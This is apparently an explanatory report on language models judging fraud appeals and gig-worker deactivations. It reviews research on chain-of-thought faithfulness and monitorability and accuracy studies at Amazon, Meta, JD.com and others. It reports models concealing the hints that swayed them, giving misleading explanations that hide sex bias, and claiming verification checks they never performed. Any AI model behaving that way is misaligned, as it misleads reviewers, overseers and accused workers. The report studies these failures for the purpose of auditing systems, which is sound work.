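The best-known measurements use planted hints. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it and should appear in a faithful chain of thought.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge hints that sway their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a reviewer should not take length as a sign that reasoning is faithful.

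Young repeated the test on 12 models with freely available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Three methods of scoring the same cases gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates, but it makes close rankings unreliable.

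Acknowledgement in the reasoning doesn't guarantee acknowledgement in the answer. In a companion study, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted wrong answer:

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
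| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score in the first study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. In such cases, a platform that kept the reasoning would have a record of the hint's influence that a worker given only the final rationale would not see.

The word search is crude. Answers are much shorter than the reasoning, so they have less room for the words, and "source" or "pattern" can appear in reasoning that doesn't mention any influence. Some of the models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Even so, none of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained any of the words, while 93% of its reasoning texts contained at least one.

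Models were especially unlikely to mention hints that referred to an earlier answer. In *Lie to Me*, they acknowledged these hints only 35.5% of the time. Files on suspected fraud contain many earlier answers, such as a risk score or a previous reviewer's rejection, and an appeal always comes with one. Neither study tested fraud cases, but a platform could easily do so by running the same appeal with and without the original verdict.

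Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found on ordinary benchmark questions. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Marek's platform could ask "Has someone else used this account?" in one run and "Has only the owner used this account?" in another. If the model answered yes to both, its reasons would not be credible, even if they sounded good.

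### Using an explanation to predict the next verdict

Hint tests are designed to find failures, and better models are misled by fewer hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a different approach in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. If an explanation accurately describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. One task was to predict whether an employee would soon leave a company. The researchers then picked a similar record from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to this new record, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation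 delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, which gives a score of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of records, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so even the best explanations removed only about a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors came from the models' inconsistency. Even a perfect predictor could have scored only 78% for Qwen3-32B, which actually scored 36%.

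Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. Models' explanations of their own answers scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. This is evidence that self-explanations are more than plausible stories, because they seem to contain information about the model that another model's explanations lack. The advantage is small compared with the 28% to 33% that the other models' explanations scored, so most of the predictive value came from reasons that any capable model could have given.

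About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would take no active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

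No one could have detected this from the first explanation, which never mentioned sex. Likewise, a neutral-sounding rationale is not enough for a courier who suspects discrimination to rule it out. However, hidden bias did not seem to be the main cause of misleading explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex and age did not.

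The study covers simple judgements on tidy records, and its setup gave the models no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. A decision about a fraud file with a dark photograph, a chat message and several pages of policy is harder to explain.

### Current models

Models newer than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 may be harder to check in some respects. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, so someone reading its reasoning is less likely to spot bad behaviour. It also reported signs of less faithful reasoning in some scenarios. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, but less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind considered Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible,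 and did not systematically report on faithfulness.

None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and each measures different things, so a platform can't use their reports to choose the most faithful model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

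A platform would have to test its own model on its own cases to find out whether the written reasons show why the model decided. Gabani's checklist for using language models in fraud work covers whether evidence supports each rationale and whether tests can detect unfaithful ones, which Gabani describes as one of the weakest areas in the published evidence. Accuracy figures don't show whether a rationale is faithful, since a model can reach the right verdict and still point reviewers to the wrong evidence.

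### Treating the rationale as an argument

A reviewer may not need to know why the model decided as it did. When a lawyer argues a case, the judge checks the evidence and the law and doesn't ask what the lawyer privately believes. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanations similarly, as arguments to evaluate. They suggest that the model set out the evidence for and against each possible decision and that a person make the decision.

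This works well for Marek's file. According to the rationale, nobody has used the old phone since 1 March and a receipt supports his explanation. The reviewer can look up the phone's use and open the receipt. If the claims are true and the policy leads from them to "Escalate", the verdict is justified, even if the model based it only on the risk score.

Checking each claim in the rationale can't reveal what the rationale omits, so the reviewer also has to read the file. To check claims about actions, the reviewer needs a record of what the model did, because a model can write that it confirmed the receipt with the shop when it had no way to contact the shop. A well-written argument can also make a reviewer less likely to notice that the verdict is wrong.

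Herrewijnen and colleagues advise treating explanations as arguments, but they also maintain that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". These positions are compatible if the purpose of the explanation is clear. A reviewer deciding whether Marek shared his account needs true claims and a sound argument. The platform needs the real cause of the decision if it wants to predict how the model will treat the next 1,000 couriers, or to repair the model after a mistake. If it rewrites its rule on selfies when the risk score was to blame, the same mistake will happen again.

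### What a worker can do with a rationale

A grounded rationale gives a worker something specific to answer. Marek can send a brighter selfie. Had the model rejected him, he could have pointed to the receipt and to rule P2, provided that the platform showed him the file and the policy along with the rationale. Steve McDougall, the Massachusetts courier, had nothing so specific. If Uber suspected collusion, one sentence to that effect would have let him explain his regular customer's frequent orders. (There is no sign that a language model had any part in his case.)

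A worker may resolve the problem the model cited and still be rejected. If the model rejected Marek because of the risk score, it could reject him again after he sends a perfect selfie, this time citing his lack of a Columbus address. A change of reasons like this is worth raising in an appeal because it suggests that the first explanation was incomplete, although new evidence can also justify the change.

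Marek can't run the faithfulness tests himself, because they need many runs of the same model on slightly different files and he has only one verdict and one rationale. Even where the law entitles him to an explanation, a paragraph from the model would not show what the verdict depended on. He could ask the platform to run his case again without the risk score or the earlier rejection, or ask a regulator or outside auditor to arrange it. The platform can do this only if it kept the exact file, the instructions and the model version it used. If it has switched to a newer model and can no longer run the old one, nobody can repeat the decision that closed his account.

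## How accurate are the verdicts in tests?

No published test appears to measure how often a language model is right about whether a courier, driver or freelancer has committed fraud. The closest evidence concerns online sellers' appeals, advertising accounts that may have been hijacked, suspicious orders at an online shop, and simulated payments. In one test, a model was correct in about 99% of cases. In another, three quarters of the accounts the model flagged were innocent. The tests differ in which cases they include, what the model could look up and who decided the right answer, so their results aren't directly comparable.

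### Two tiers of review at Amazon

Du and colleagues describe a language model that reviews real appeals from Amazon sellers. When Amazon restricts a seller, the seller can appeal to a first reviewer, called the maker. If the maker rejects the appeal, a second reviewer, the checker, examines it again and can reverse the decision. The study covers only appeals that a maker had rejected, and the model's task is to reach the same decision as the checker.

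Some of these appeals don't concern fraud. In the paper's worked example, a customer complained in January 2025 that some food had arrived three months out of date, and Amazon at first ruled against the seller under a zero-tolerance policy. The seller sent purchase orders and stock records, then a report from an independent warehouse inspection. The case took 107 days and three stages of appeal. In the final review, Amazon contacted the supplier, treated the complaint as one defect among more than 4,500 transactions, and ruled in the seller's favor.

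Checkers often reverse a rejection because they checked a source the maker did not, such as a supplier database or a transaction log. In the test cases, successful appeals involved an average of 4.9 such checks and unsuccessful ones 2.0. A language model that has only the maker's file therefore lacks the facts that decided the case, but must still give a verdict and a rationale. Checkers' rationales mention confirmed suppliers and verified invoices, so a model that imitates them convincingly will probably mention these too. Du and colleagues give the example "the supplier documentation appears authentic", written without any check of the documents.

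To prevent this, they make the model separate four things:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | An invoice in the file |
| Action | Compare the invoice with a registry of suppliers |
| Factor | The seller really did buy from this supplier |
| Decision | Reinstate the seller |

Every factor must rest on an action, and every action on evidence. The system takes the kinds of action from records of what reviewers did in earlier cases, so the model can't make up new ones. Those records also pair each reason a maker gave for rejecting an appeal with the checker's response.

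For a new appeal, the system lists the maker's reasons, finds up to five similar past cases and identifies which checks settled the same points. It then searches the new file for evidence that supports those checks. If an essential check has no support, the system returns "request more information" and specifies what is needed, such as the original purchase invoice. It can still reinstate the seller if the gap is less important.

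This resembles the "Escalate" verdict in Marek's case, where the model listed a clear selfie as the missing item. But the system treats a check as verified when the file contains evidence that fully supports it, and it doesn't call the supplier, so someone still has to find out whether the invoice is genuine.

### About two dozen test cases

Before the system went live, Du and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on past appeals. A plain model matched the checker 70.8% of the time. The match rate rose to 87.5% when the model had to ground its actions in evidence and could request more information, and the full system reached 95.8%.

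The test behind these percentages was small, but its exact size is unclear. The percentages fit 17, 21 and 23 correct answers out of 24, but the paper's appendix describes 27 test cases, and the results for two other methods (37.0% and 63.0%) fit 27 but not 24. A third result, 66.7%, fits either number. The study covers just over 260 appeals, including 136 live ones, and set aside a fifth of the rest, about 25, for this test.

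A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty a small test leaves, by giving a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The usual textbook formula works badly here. After a perfect score, for instance, it gives a range with no width at all, as if the system could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian method for small tests, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no results. The Wilson intervals for Amazon's test are wide:

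| Method | Published accuracy | Count that fits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 70.8% | 17 of 24 | 51–85% |
| Plain model that can request information | 87.5% | 21 of 24 | 69–96% |
| Full system | 95.8% | 23 of 24 | 80–99% |
| Majority vote of similar past cases | 37.0% | 10 of 27 | 22–56% |
| Model shown similar past cases | 63.0% | 17 of 27 | 44–78% |
| The same, and can request information | 66.7% | 18 of 27 | 48–81% |

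The full system's advantage over the plain model is only six cases. The plain model's score is also less impressive than it looks. Checkers had reinstated the seller in 19 of the 27 test cases, so a program that always answered "reinstate" would have scored 70%.

Du and colleagues conclude that showing a model similar past cases without the four-part structure makes it less accurate, because accuracy fell from 70.8% to 63.0%. This is very weak evidence that past cases confuse the model. If the counts in the table are right, it gave 17 correct answers in both tests, out of 24 cases in the first and 27 in the second.

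The scoring also helps any method that can request more information. A request counts as correct if the checker relied on something that wasn't in the file, even though the checker still reached a decision. This is reasonable, because a model that lacks a crucial fact should request it. But the rise from 17 to 21 correct answers may come partly from this additional way to be marked correct, and the paper doesn't report how many of the correct answers were requests.

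### The 136 live appeals

The system began judging live appeals on 17 January 2026. For the first 136, Du and colleagues give the precision and recall of each verdict. Precision is here the share of the system's verdicts of one kind that the checker agreed with, and recall is the share of the checker's decisions of that kind that the system matched. Together with the totals, these figures allow only one arrangement of the cases:

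| Checker's decision | System: reinstate | System: reject | System: request information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstate | 47 | 1 | 0 | 48 |
| Reject | 0 | 84 | 3 | 87 |
| Request information | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 85 | 4 | 136 |

The system agreed with the checker in 132 of 136 cases (97.1%, with an interval of 93% to 99%). The paper's abstract and conclusion give 96.3%, which would be 131 cases. This agreement is good evidence that the system can reproduce the checkers' decisions, since rejecting every appeal would have matched only 64% of them.

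Du and colleagues write that the disagreements "were not reasoning failures". They say the system correctly recognised that it lacked information, which the checkers had obtained by using internal tools or having someone inspect the stock. That explanation fits the three appeals in which the system requested information and the checker rejected the seller, but not the fourth disagreement, in which the system rejected a seller whom the checker reinstated. The checker may well have had information that the system lacked, but in that case the system should have requested it.

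The paper also emphasizes the system's "100% precision on approvals", meaning that checkers had reinstated all 47 sellers whom the system would have reinstated. With only 47 cases, the interval is 92% to 100%. More importantly, this figure is mainly useful to Amazon, which doesn't want to readmit sellers it has good reason to block. A system that reinstated one obviously innocent seller and rejected everyone else would also have 100% precision on approvals.

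In one of 48 cases, the system rejected a seller who deserved to be reinstated, if the checkers were right about all 48. The true rate of this error could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 11%.

The table also shows that checkers reversed 48 of the 136 rejections by makers (35%, with an interval of 28% to 44%). Without the second tier, more than a third of these sellers would have stayed blocked. Du and colleagues say that makers work from fragmented and overlapping guidelines and do fewer checks, so the reversals don't necessarily mean that makers were careless. Because the study leaves out appeals that makers accepted, 35% is not the overturn rate for all of Amazon's penalties.

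Like these appeals, couriers' appeals would involve scanned documents, messages and a first decision that may be wrong. But a seller can usually produce invoices and stock records, while a courier accused of sharing an account may have little to send beyond a selfie and an explanation. Amazon could also train and test its system on decisions made by a second tier of reviewers. A platform whose reviewers merely confirm each other's rejections would have much poorer examples to use.

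### Agreement with a reviewer and being right

Like Persona's figure for its agent, Amazon's 97% measures agreement with reviewers. The test treats the reviewer's decision as correct, so the system is scored as right even when it repeats a wrongful rejection. Du and colleagues also don't say whether reviewers saw the system's verdict before deciding, which could have increased the agreement.

A Meta study, *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how inaccurate trained reviewers can be. It covers business advertising accounts that hijackers may have taken over. For the hardest cases, the researchers compared the verdicts of trained, outsourced reviewers with those of specialists, who reconciled the conflicting evidence and decided what had happened.

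The reviewers agreed with the specialists on 84% of these accounts, and on 75% in an earlier set. Even the 84% figure overstates their accuracy, because only about 15% of the accounts were hijacked, and a reviewer who cleared every account would have agreed with the specialists about as often. The trained reviewers found only 52% of the hijacked accounts, and only 51% of the accounts they called hijacked were. Specialists can be wrong too, but they had the time and expertise to look further.

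### Honest accounts that look suspicious

Palma and colleagues also tested a language-model agent on the hard cases. It had 31 tools for looking up details such as the age of a web address, payment patterns and the history of an advertisement's creator. Its instructions were to assume that an account had not been hijacked unless it found clear, strong evidence.

The agent found 92% of the hijacked accounts, but its precision was only 25%, so three of every four accounts it called hijacked were not. Of its 138 false positives, 109 were businesses that had changed the content, language or target country of their advertisements. The agent flagged these ordinary changes even though it had been instructed to presume innocence. Marek's situation is uncomfortably similar, in that a new phone and a new city look suspicious because they are new.

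Meta responded by taking the final decision away from the agent. The agent now fills in predefined fields describing what it found, and a combination of learned rules and a statistical model decides, much as at Monzo. Precision rose to 45%, and the share of hijacked accounts found fell to 66%. The change removed 97 of the 138 false positives but caused the system to miss 13 more hijacked accounts. Most verdicts take effect without human review, which Meta reserves for some accounts where a mistake would be especially damaging.

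This test is the closest to a decision about a worker's account, because it used real accounts, an agent that gathers its own evidence, and a standard set by specialists. But Meta responds to a hijacking by notifying the owner and helping recover the account, which is less severe than permanent deactivation. The agent also ran on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Palma and colleagues did not test whether a stronger model or a better prompt would have solved the problem without the extra rules.

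Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SHERLOCK*, found an even worse problem with false positives at JD.com, a large Chinese online shop. Fifteen of the company's risk experts labelled 1,000 suspicious cases as malicious or benign. The researchers then compared the company's existing fraud software with language models that had no special knowledge of JD.com and with two small models they had adapted to it:

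| System | False positive rate | Share of malicious cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules and conventional machine learning | 4% | 82% |
| Four language models without adaptation | 58–90% | 65–74% |
| Two adapted language models | 10–15% | 84–86% |

One unadapted model classified 20 restaurant orders from the same internet address as a definitive sign of bots or coordinated fraud. The experts knew that people in an office or on a campus often order lunch from the same place. The model also mislabelled purchases from "Treasure Island", JD.com's auction service for second-hand goods and clearance items, as valuable collectibles that a speculator might hoard.

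The adapted models did better because the researchers had trained them on experts' reasoning and given them a searchable collection of 1,850 terms, past cases and rules. Forty of these entries were innocent explanations for patterns that look suspicious. A delivery platform could write similar entries about siblings who share wifi or couriers who replace a broken phone. Amazon would have needed such an entry for the mother and son it suspended from Mechanical Turk.

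Even after adaptation, the language models caught slightly more fraud than the older software but flagged at least twice as many benign cases. A platform might accept this if each flag led only to a careful review, but not if it led straight to deactivation.

In JD.com's live trial, experts accepted 82% of the adapted system's analyses, compared with 31% of the old software's template-based explanations. The average review also fell from about 15 minutes to 3. Better analyses would explain both changes, but reviewers who spend less time on each case may also notice fewer mistakes, so a higher acceptance rate does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

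### Simulated payments

Simulated data include the correct answers, because the program that creates each transaction also records whether it is fraudulent. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, used simulated mobile payments to test whether a language-model agent could improve on a conventional fraud classifier.

The test used 60 transactions, 30 fraudulent and 30 legitimate, all from the range where the classifier was unsure. For each transaction, the agent could look up the details, the classifier's score and the main factors behind it, the links between the accounts involved, and the most similar labelled transactions. It had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and write a rationale.

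The agent was right 39 times (65%, interval 52–76%). Treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud gave 43 correct answers (72%, interval 59–81%). The two methods gave different verdicts on eight transactions. In six of these, the agent replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, each time with a coherent rationale.

The test gives no reason to think that the agent helped, but eight cases are too few to prove that it was worse. If the agent were equally likely to correct the classifier's wrong decisions and to change its right ones to wrong ones, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time.

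In all eight disagreements, the classifier suspected fraud and the agent cleared the transaction. The agent was right to clear two legitimate transactions but missed six frauds. On a platform, those six mistakes would have favoured the suspects.

In one of the six, the agent called the classifier's score, which pointed to fraud, "the strongest piece of evidence". The agent still cleared the transaction because the most similar legitimate example was closer to it than the most similar fraudulent one. A reviewer could at least have noticed this contradiction by reading the rationale.

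The agent never escalated a case to a person, although all 60 cases were difficult for the classifier. A platform can't assume that a model will escalate difficult cases just because it has the option. Sharma tried a separate rule that escalated a case when the agent contradicted a fairly confident classifier. The rule caught two of the agent's errors, but Sharma had designed it after looking at the same 60 cases. A platform might prefer to escalate whenever the model's stated confidence is low, but Gabani found no study of fraud or investigation that reported whether stated confidence is reliable.

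Sharma suggests that the agent had little chance of beating the classifier because all its tools drew on the same data. Likewise, asking a language model to reconsider Marek's risk score would add little if it were given only the new phone and the new city. It might help if it also read his receipt and his message, which are new evidence.

*FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results for credit card fraud. In its system, called the FAA framework in an earlier version of the paper, several agents plan an investigation, write code to search the transaction records, draw charts and interpret them. For example, if someone uses a card 500 miles from the owner's home, the agents can map the week's purchases and check whether the owner often shops there. Another agent then reads the final report and decides whether the transaction was fraudulent.

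The researchers tested the system on 500 transactions from each of two simulated datasets, and half of each sample was fraudulent. The system caught between 97.6% and 99.2% of the frauds, and between 96.8% and 98.8% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged between 3 and 8 of the 250 legitimate transactions in each sample, depending on the dataset and on whether it could use charts.

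Several differences might explain why this system did so much better than Sharma's agent. This system could search a cardholder's whole history instead of relying on a classifier's data. Its test cases were not limited to ones that a classifier found difficult. It also used GPT-5 mini, while Sharma's agent used the older Llama 3.3. No experiment has separated these effects.

Shuster and colleagues also had their system investigate the 1,500 transactions, out of roughly half a million, about which a conventional detector was least certain. The share of all frauds caught rose from 68% to 74% in one dataset and from 69% to 79% in the other, with fewer false positives. This is the best evidence in these studies that an agent can improve a conventional detector's results, provided the agent can look for new evidence.

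However, simulations can make fraud too easy to find. Sharma found that the payment simulator had accidentally left a clue in the senders' balances. The change in balance matched the amount sent in more than 99% of frauds but only 21% of legitimate transactions, so Sharma had to remove the balances to make the test meaningful. In one of the card datasets, Shuster and colleagues had to delete the word "fraud" from merchants' names. Other such clues may remain.

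Both studies also used samples in which half of the transactions were fraudulent. Fraud is much rarer among ordinary accounts, so precision would be lower there even if the system made mistakes at the same rate. In the card study, no fraud analyst checked the investigations. Two other language models rated the quality of the evidence and classed all of it as relevant.

Simulated cardholders also never explain their actions, but a courier's explanation may contain the decisive fact. His phone may have broken, or his sister may have had a spare room, and the platform's records would show neither.

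### Models and untrained people

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared seven language models with 1,201 American adults. Each gave advice on investments that were fraudulent, risky but legal, or ordinary, such as a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The adults endorsed 13% to 14% of the frauds in their first answers, while the models endorsed none.

The models also endorsed ordinary investments less often than people did, 44% of the time compared with 78%. They often declined to recommend index funds but almost never warned against them, so the lower rate isn't evidence that the models mistook these funds for fraud. If a platform restored accounts only when a model vouched for the worker, the same caution would keep honest people out of work.

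When the investor insisted that a fraudulent scheme was a good idea, the models switched from withholding an endorsement to giving one in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 responses, although GPT-4o mini's warnings became much weaker. Models can be less consistent in more routine decisions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Follow-Up Effect* that some approval models gave the same unverified claim different weight depending on when it arrived.

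Powdthavee's comparison gives only a rough idea of how accurately a model would judge workers' accounts. The participants were members of the public, not trained fraud reviewers, and they judged investment offers instead of a person's conduct. Many of the frauds were also textbook examples, such as a promised return of 40% a year with no ups and downs, which a model can recognise as impossible from general knowledge. A courier's file rarely contains such clear evidence of fraud, though deliveries in two distant cities at the same moment would be an example.

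## How many honest workers are wrongly removed, and how can anyone tell?

No platform appears to publish what share of the workers it removes for fraud are honest. Outsiders have counted how many removed workers get their accounts back, but their figures range from under 4% to 90%. Test results don't show how many honest workers are removed either. A system that looks accurate when tested on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent cases can be wrong about most of the people it flags when it screens a whole workforce, because most workers are honest.

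### One percent of a million

Suppose a platform screens one million accounts, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraud and has a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest accounts | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is only 9,000 out of 18,900, or 48%, because there are 99 honest workers for every fraudster. In general:

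precision = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, c is the share of fraud that the system catches, and f is the false positive rate. If the system stays the same and only the base rate changes, the results for one million accounts look like this:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
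| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The number of honest workers wrongly flagged hardly changes with the fraud rate until fraud becomes very common, but the number of fraudsters flagged alongside them does. As a platform reduces fraud, its flags therefore become less trustworthy unless it adjusts the system along the way.

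The bottom row resembles Shuster and colleagues' balanced tests on simulated card payments, where precision was at least 96.8%. If only 1% of payments were fraudulent and the error rates stayed the same, their system's precision would be between 24% and 46%.

To reach a precision of 95% at a base rate of 1%, the system in the example would have to flag no more than about one in 2,100 honest accounts. A test with 250 honest accounts couldn't reliably distinguish such a system from one that wrongly flags ten times as many, since either could produce no false positives in the test.

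A second check before a flagged account is removed can prevent many wrongful removals. Of the 18,900 flagged accounts, 48% are fraudulent. If a second check had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were independent of the first system's, it would confirm 8,100 fraudulent accounts and only 99 honest ones. That independence is hard to achieve. Looking again at Marek's new phone and new city would raise the same suspicion, whereas a brighter selfie would be new evidence.

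### Why the mistakes stay hidden

When a system misses a fraudster, the loss often turns up later, for example as a refund claim or a payment from a stolen card. A wrongful removal leaves no such evidence, because the worker can't make the further deliveries that would have shown the suspicion to be mistaken.

Gregory Hardin's experience is close to Marek's invented one. Hardin had driven for Uber for roughly two years when he logged in from a new iPhone in 2026. He told Walk-Morris (2026), in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*, that Uber objected to the login from a different device and that he lost his account within about two weeks of buying the phone. He appealed at length and emailed the company repeatedly, without success. The article doesn't mention a language model. If Hardin's account is accurate, Uber would presumably still count his removal as correct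 in its figures. If a platform trains its next model on verdicts like that one, it also trains the model to treat a new phone as a sign of fraud.

Appeals reveal some mistakes, but only among workers who appeal. In Human Rights Watch's Texas survey, most deactivated workers said the platform had given them no explanation or an inadequate one, and almost all had struggled to understand how to appeal. Language is another obstacle. In a Seattle survey of 134 drivers, 83% did not speak English as a first language, according to *UW study* (2023), a press release from Drivers Union, which represents drivers there.

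An honest worker can lose an appeal. Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* describes a couple from Gambia who had bought a new car for $50,000 so that both could drive for a ride-hailing company. The company deactivated the account for "fraudulent documents". The couple checked their paperwork and found that the mechanic who inspected the car had written its model year as 2021 instead of 2022. They sent a corrected form through the company's appeal process, and the company answered that its decision was final. It apologized and reversed the decision only after Drivers Union took up the case. Without the union's help, the company's statistics would have recorded the case as fraud with a failed appeal.

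Winning an appeal does not prove innocence either. Joe Covington, one of the Chicago drivers whom ABC7 Chicago helped, had been trying to get back on Uber since 2022. Uber reinstated him because it had banned him "under previous policies", but still said that his vehicle inspection document contained altered dates, which he denies. Counting every reinstatement as a wrongful removal would include his case, even though Uber would not consider it wrongful.

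### The 80% from Washington State

*FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a tool for calculating drivers' lost wages, cites a study from Washington State that found platforms overturned 80% of deactivation decisions on appeal. Later in the paper, the figure covers only drivers who "qualified for representation" between July 2021 and December 2023, so it may not show how often platforms are wrong overall.

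Both passages cite Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023). *Deactivation with and without Representation* evaluates a Seattle city ordinance, not a state scheme, and covers 1 July 2021 to 31 January 2023. It came out in summer 2023, so it can't support a figure for that December. The researchers analysed about 1,400 cases from a resolution centre that Drivers Union ran for the city, along with the survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16.

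The meaning of the 80% reinstatement rate depends on which drivers were included. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports 1,420 cases and says that about 80% of drivers the union helped through the centre got their accounts back. If that meant 80% of all 1,420 cases, 1,136 drivers would have been reinstated. However, Drivers Union counted 140 reactivations in the second half of 2021, and the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *2022 Year in Review* counts 386 in 2022, for a total of 526. January 2023 is very unlikely to have added the other 610, so the 80% probably applies to a smaller group.

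The 80% therefore probably describes a smaller group. If the 526 reactivations were 80% of that group, it would contain about 660 drivers, perhaps those whose cases the union had taken on and finished. This is an inference from the published totals, as neither the press release nor the newspaper report gives the group's exact size.

The group was far from a random sample of removed drivers. In 2021, nearly 3,000 drivers used the centre's services. The union identified 560 deactivations that it considered unwarranted and represented 479 drivers. A lawyer who chooses promising cases should win more often than the average removed driver would. Lyft made the related objection that the study looked only at the resolution centre and ignored other ways of asking for a review.

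The 80% figure also includes almost no cases of suspected fraud. Among the 479 drivers represented in 2021, 0.6% were accused of fraudulent activity and 0.2% of having a duplicate account, about four people in total. Another 18% had a "documentation issue", and some of those may have been fraud accusations like the one against the Gambian couple. But over half of the study's cases concerned what Schwartz called minor issues, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy in place of an original. A driver who renews a licence and returns to work counts towards the 80% even though the company made no mistake.

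The city scheme has since ended. The statewide appeals that replaced it exclude allegations of "willful or knowing commitment of fraud", according to the state labour department (L&I) page *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. Later results from Washington may therefore provide even less evidence about workers whom a platform accuses of deliberate fraud.

### What an overturn rate can prove

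An overturn rate would have limits even with perfect records. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 workers, 200 of them appeal, and 160 win, with every appeal decided correctly. The overturn rate is 80%, but it covers only the 200 workers who appealed.

It has then removed at least 160 honest workers, or 16% of the 1,000. That is the right answer if all 800 who stayed silent were fraudsters who knew they would lose. But perhaps all 800 were honest and gave up, found other work or never saw the email. In that case the platform removed 960 honest workers, or 96%. The appeals can't show where the truth lies between these figures:

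lowest possible share = appeals won ÷ workers removed

highest possible share = (appeals won + workers who did not appeal) ÷ workers removed

The gap between the lowest and highest possible shares of wrongly removed workers always equals the share of removed workers who did not appeal, here 80 percentage points. If the platform also decides some appeals wrongly, even the 16% minimum is unreliable.

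Overturn rates can also change even if the removals stay the same. Suppose the platform in the example makes appealing so easy that another 600 people appeal, all of them guilty, and all lose. The overturn rate drops from 80% to 20%, although the same 1,000 people have lost their accounts for the same reasons. A platform with a low overturn rate may have careful reviewers, reviewers who are reluctant to reverse decisions, or an easy appeal process.

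Amazon's checkers reversed 35% of first-tier rejections. This is somewhat better evidence, because the second review didn't depend on which rejected sellers chose to persist. But it covers only sellers who had appealed.

### Counts from other places

Reinstatement figures differ wildly, mostly because they count different people:

| Place and period | Whom the figure covers | Share who got back |
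|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2019 to July 2026 | All deactivated ride-hailing drivers in city data | About 3.5% |
| Seattle, July 2021 to January 2023 | Drivers whom a union assisted | About 80% |
| New York City, 2024 | Cases that a guild partly funded by Uber opened | 90%, by the guild's count |
| New York City, survey published in 2025 | Uber drivers who appealed and answered a drivers' group's survey | About 5% |

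These figures cover removals for any reason, not only suspected fraud. None of them shows whether a language model took part in a decision.

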